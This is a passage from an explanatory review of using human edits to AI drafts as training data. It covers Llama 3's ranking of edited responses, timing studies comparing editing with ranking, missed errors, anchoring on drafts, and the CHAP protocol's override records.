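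The messages-only condition also left out feedback the experts had already given in other ways. If they had only been able to write messages, they would probably have put some of their edits into words. The result shows what a developer loses by ignoring edits that people make anyway. That loss is likely to be larger than the benefit of adding an editing function to a chat window. The study doesn't show whether edits are better than binary comparisons, because nobody in it made such comparisons.

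### Ranking an edited response above the original

For the models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required annotators to pick one of two responses and say how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". For the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could also edit the response they had picked to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. In the data for the vision model, annotators used edits to correct inaccuracies.

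Such a ranking contains three pairs, but the annotator compared only the original two responses. The edited response comes first because the developers assume, as in coactive learning, that an edit is an improvement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) makes the same assumption about people's corrections to a robot's behaviour.

The ranking doesn't record the size of the improvement, so a moved comma counts the same as a corrected drug dose. Grades like those in Llama 2 would distinguish the two if annotators also applied them to their own edits.

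Meta's work on code suggests one reason why improving responses can be useful. The developers first kept only answers that another model gave a perfect score for correctness and style. Benchmark performance fell because this filter mostly removed the hard prompts. The developers then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until those answers passed, which kept the prompts in the training data. A comparison can't supply a passing answer if both answers are bad.

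Later evidence on improved responses comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, which trained models on chains of revisions. Annotators marked the passages they disliked and explained why, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote its own responses accordingly. People then compared answers from the trained models. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

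| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Original response against the version with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Original response against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version against the next | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over ordinary comparisons means the last model should win about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Training on each step did only slightly better than training on the full rewrite, and the difference wasn't significant. The study supports using improved responses as winners, but a language model wrote those responses, so the study doesn't show that text edited by people works equally well.

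### What edits cost

The same study comes closest to a comparison at equal annotator time. Judging a pair took 419 seconds, while judging it and marking passages took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Annotators presumably spent most of that time reading the two long answers. In the same hours, they could have made about 9% more ordinary comparisons, which seems unlikely to close a gap of 169 points. Marking passages adds little time because annotators don't have to write the improved text.

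In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to correct text. Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts. They either ranked four responses, edited one response by hand, or used the researchers' tool for correcting a response step by step. With this tool, the annotator finds the first wrong token and replaces it by clicking one of 20 alternatives from the model or by typing. The model then rewrites everything after that point, and the annotator continues from there.

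| Measure | Ranking four responses | Editing by hand | Correcting step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with a response good enough to imitate | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Workload reported by annotators (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Editing by hand took twice as long as ranking on a typical prompt, but the mean times were similar because ranking was very slow on some prompts. Editing was faster for collecting good responses to imitate. It took about 12 minutes per usable response, compared with about 22 for ranking, because about half of the prompts had no usable response among the four. Ranking was faster for collecting preference pairs, producing more than six times as many per hour, although the six pairs from each ranking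 overlap. Four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a ranking provides at most 4.6 bits, while an edit can provide more.

Correcting step by step did well on every measure, partly because fixing an error early stopped the model from repeating it later. The tool also records the 20 alternatives on display, so the developer knows part of the choice set. But the study is very small, and the annotators used a different interface for each method, which could explain some of the differences. Yang and colleagues compared the annotations, not models trained on them.

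None of these studies had two groups of annotators spend equal time, one on binary comparisons and the other on edits, and then trained a model on each group's data. The claim that edits by people are a better use of annotators' time has therefore not been tested directly.

Time savings are also uncertain when editing is part of someone's job. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials at real clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Many felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. A log of edits from such a clinic would mostly cover drafts that clinicians thought worth using. The unused drafts may have been bad, or clinicians may never have opened them.

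### Errors that editors miss

Editing removes many errors but leaves some. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the editor has to notice that something is missing.

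An error that the editor misses does more harm in imitation than in preference learning. Imitation trains the model to write everything in the final text, including the error. In DPO, text before the first edit is identical in the winner and the loser, so it cancels out of the reward gap. Later text that the editor left alone doesn't cancel exactly, because the model predicts it from different preceding text in each version, but much of its effect should still cancel.

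### Anchoring on the draft

People may also keep wording that they would not have chosen. Measuring this anchoring effect requires a version that the same person, or a similar one, wrote without seeing the draft. The onPanda study offers only indirect evidence. It measured the perplexity of the final texts, which is how improbable a text is under the model that wrote the draft. Perplexity was 36% higher than normal after editing by hand, but less than 1% higher after step-by-step correction.

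Both methods started from the same drafts and had to meet the same standard, so how much of the model's style survives seems to depend on the tool as well as on what people want. Yang and colleagues count closeness to the model's style as an advantage because the model learns such text more easily. This closeness also means that an unedited sentence is weak evidence that the annotator liked it. In their wider use of the tool, 97% of the tokens in approved responses came directly from the model, and the record doesn't show which of them the annotator would have written differently.

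Text edited by hand has higher perplexity, so the learned reward may reflect who wrote the text instead of how good it is. The same problem can arise with pairs from a large and a small model.

### Taste and expertise

Some edits correct faults that most experts would recognise, while others reflect one person's taste. Wang and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by checking whether one expert's criteria also appeared on other people's lists for the same task. About 68% of the criteria for abstracts and 71% of those for charts appeared on more than 60% of the other lists. The rest were personal, such as one writer's liking for numbered points in an abstract, which another writer avoided.

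Agents generally improved more on personal criteria than on shared ones. With notes on abstracts, they gained 6.2 points on personal criteria and 0.3 on shared ones. This is useful for an assistant with a single user, but a reason for caution when a developer pools edits from many people. When the researchers merged the notes from different writers, the agent scored 2.7 points lower on new abstracts than an agent without notes. Conflicting tastes can't fully explain the drop, because the merged notes lowered the score on shared criteria by 4.4 points and raised it slightly on personal ones. For charts, merging the notes raised the overall score by 1.1 points.

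Edits by novices may be harder to interpret than edits by experts. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Cinematic Language*, interviewed six experienced filmmakers and four design students about making videos with AI. The students could say what effect they wanted, such as making a character seem isolated, but not whether to change the framing, the composition or the camera movement. A novice's edit may therefore show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it. The paper's system looks for choices that recur in similar tasks and asks the creator to confirm a learned preference before applying it. This should filter out some accidental choices, but a novice can also repeat the same mistake.

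The interviews didn't measure the quality of edits, but the study by Wang and colleagues gives a related hint. When experts wrote criteria by hand without looking at a particular result, the PhD students' lists caught about as many faults as the lists developed during the sessions, while the chart makers' lists caught clearly fewer. The researchers suspect the groups differed in training and motivation, but the groups also had different tasks.

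### What a record of an edit should contain

The original and edited texts don't show why someone made a change or whether they had the authority to make it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording work shared by people and AI agents. Under CHAP, a reviewer can approve a draft, reject it, or override it, which means approving a modified version. The table lists the main parts of an override record and how a developer could use each one in training.

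| Part of the record | Use in training |
|---|---|
| The draft | The losing text in a preference pair |
| The changes and the final version | The winning text, and where it differs |
| The reason, with tags and the policies that apply | The context or criterion behind the change |
| The reviewer, whose role is stored in a separate list of participants | Estimating skill, or checking authority |
| Whether the edit kept the original decision | Separating poor wording from poor judgement |

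In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer makes one paragraph warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The reviewer's stated reason is that the draft was too formal for a customer of eight years who had experienced repeated failures. This reason supplies history that the agent's input may not include. Without that history, training on the pair of texts could teach the agent to offer credits to everyone who complains.

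The last row of the table matters because the same kind of edit can have two meanings. A reviewer might reword an explanation of why an insurance claim failed because the agent explained a correct decision badly, or might decide that the claim should succeed because the agent's decision was wrong. The protocol has a yes-or-no field for whether the original decision was preserved, but people may fill it in differently. The example record marks the decision as preserved, although the reviewer also requested a credit. An edit that changes both the tone and the outcome would be more useful for training if the reviewer recorded the two changes separately.

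The example identifies the draft by a hash, a short code calculated from the text. The hash can prove which draft the reviewer saw, but nobody can reconstruct the draft from it. A developer who wants to train on the record must also store the text, which may conflict with rules on deleting personal data.

The protocol distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never responds, so silence doesn't have to count as approval. But it can't detect a reviewer who approves a draft without reading it. The times of the request and the decision could reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the draft. A long delay is only weak evidence that they read it, since they may have been doing something else.

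The protocol also has a "shadow" mode, which records the agent's output without delivering it. Shahid and colleagues intend this mode for testing new agents, but researchers could also use it to measure anchoring. If a person does the same task without seeing the agent's output, they produce the independent version that ordinary edit logs lack, and researchers can compare it with the agent's.

Finally, a developer needs to know why a draft was reviewed. Shahid and colleagues give an example of a policy in which people review all low-confidence drafts and only a sample of high-confidence ones. Suppose an agent writes 200 low-confidence drafts, of which 40% need changes, and 800 high-confidence drafts, of which 10% do. If people review all of the first group and 5% of the second, they will change 84 of the 240 drafts they see, or 35%, although only 16% of all 1,000 drafts need changes. The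 protocol can record the reason for each review, which would let a developer correct the estimate by giving the sampled drafts more weight.

Shahid and colleagues warn that overrides can be wrong, because reviewers can be biased, inconsistent or rushed. The protocol is still a draft, and they leave its evaluation in real workplaces to future work.
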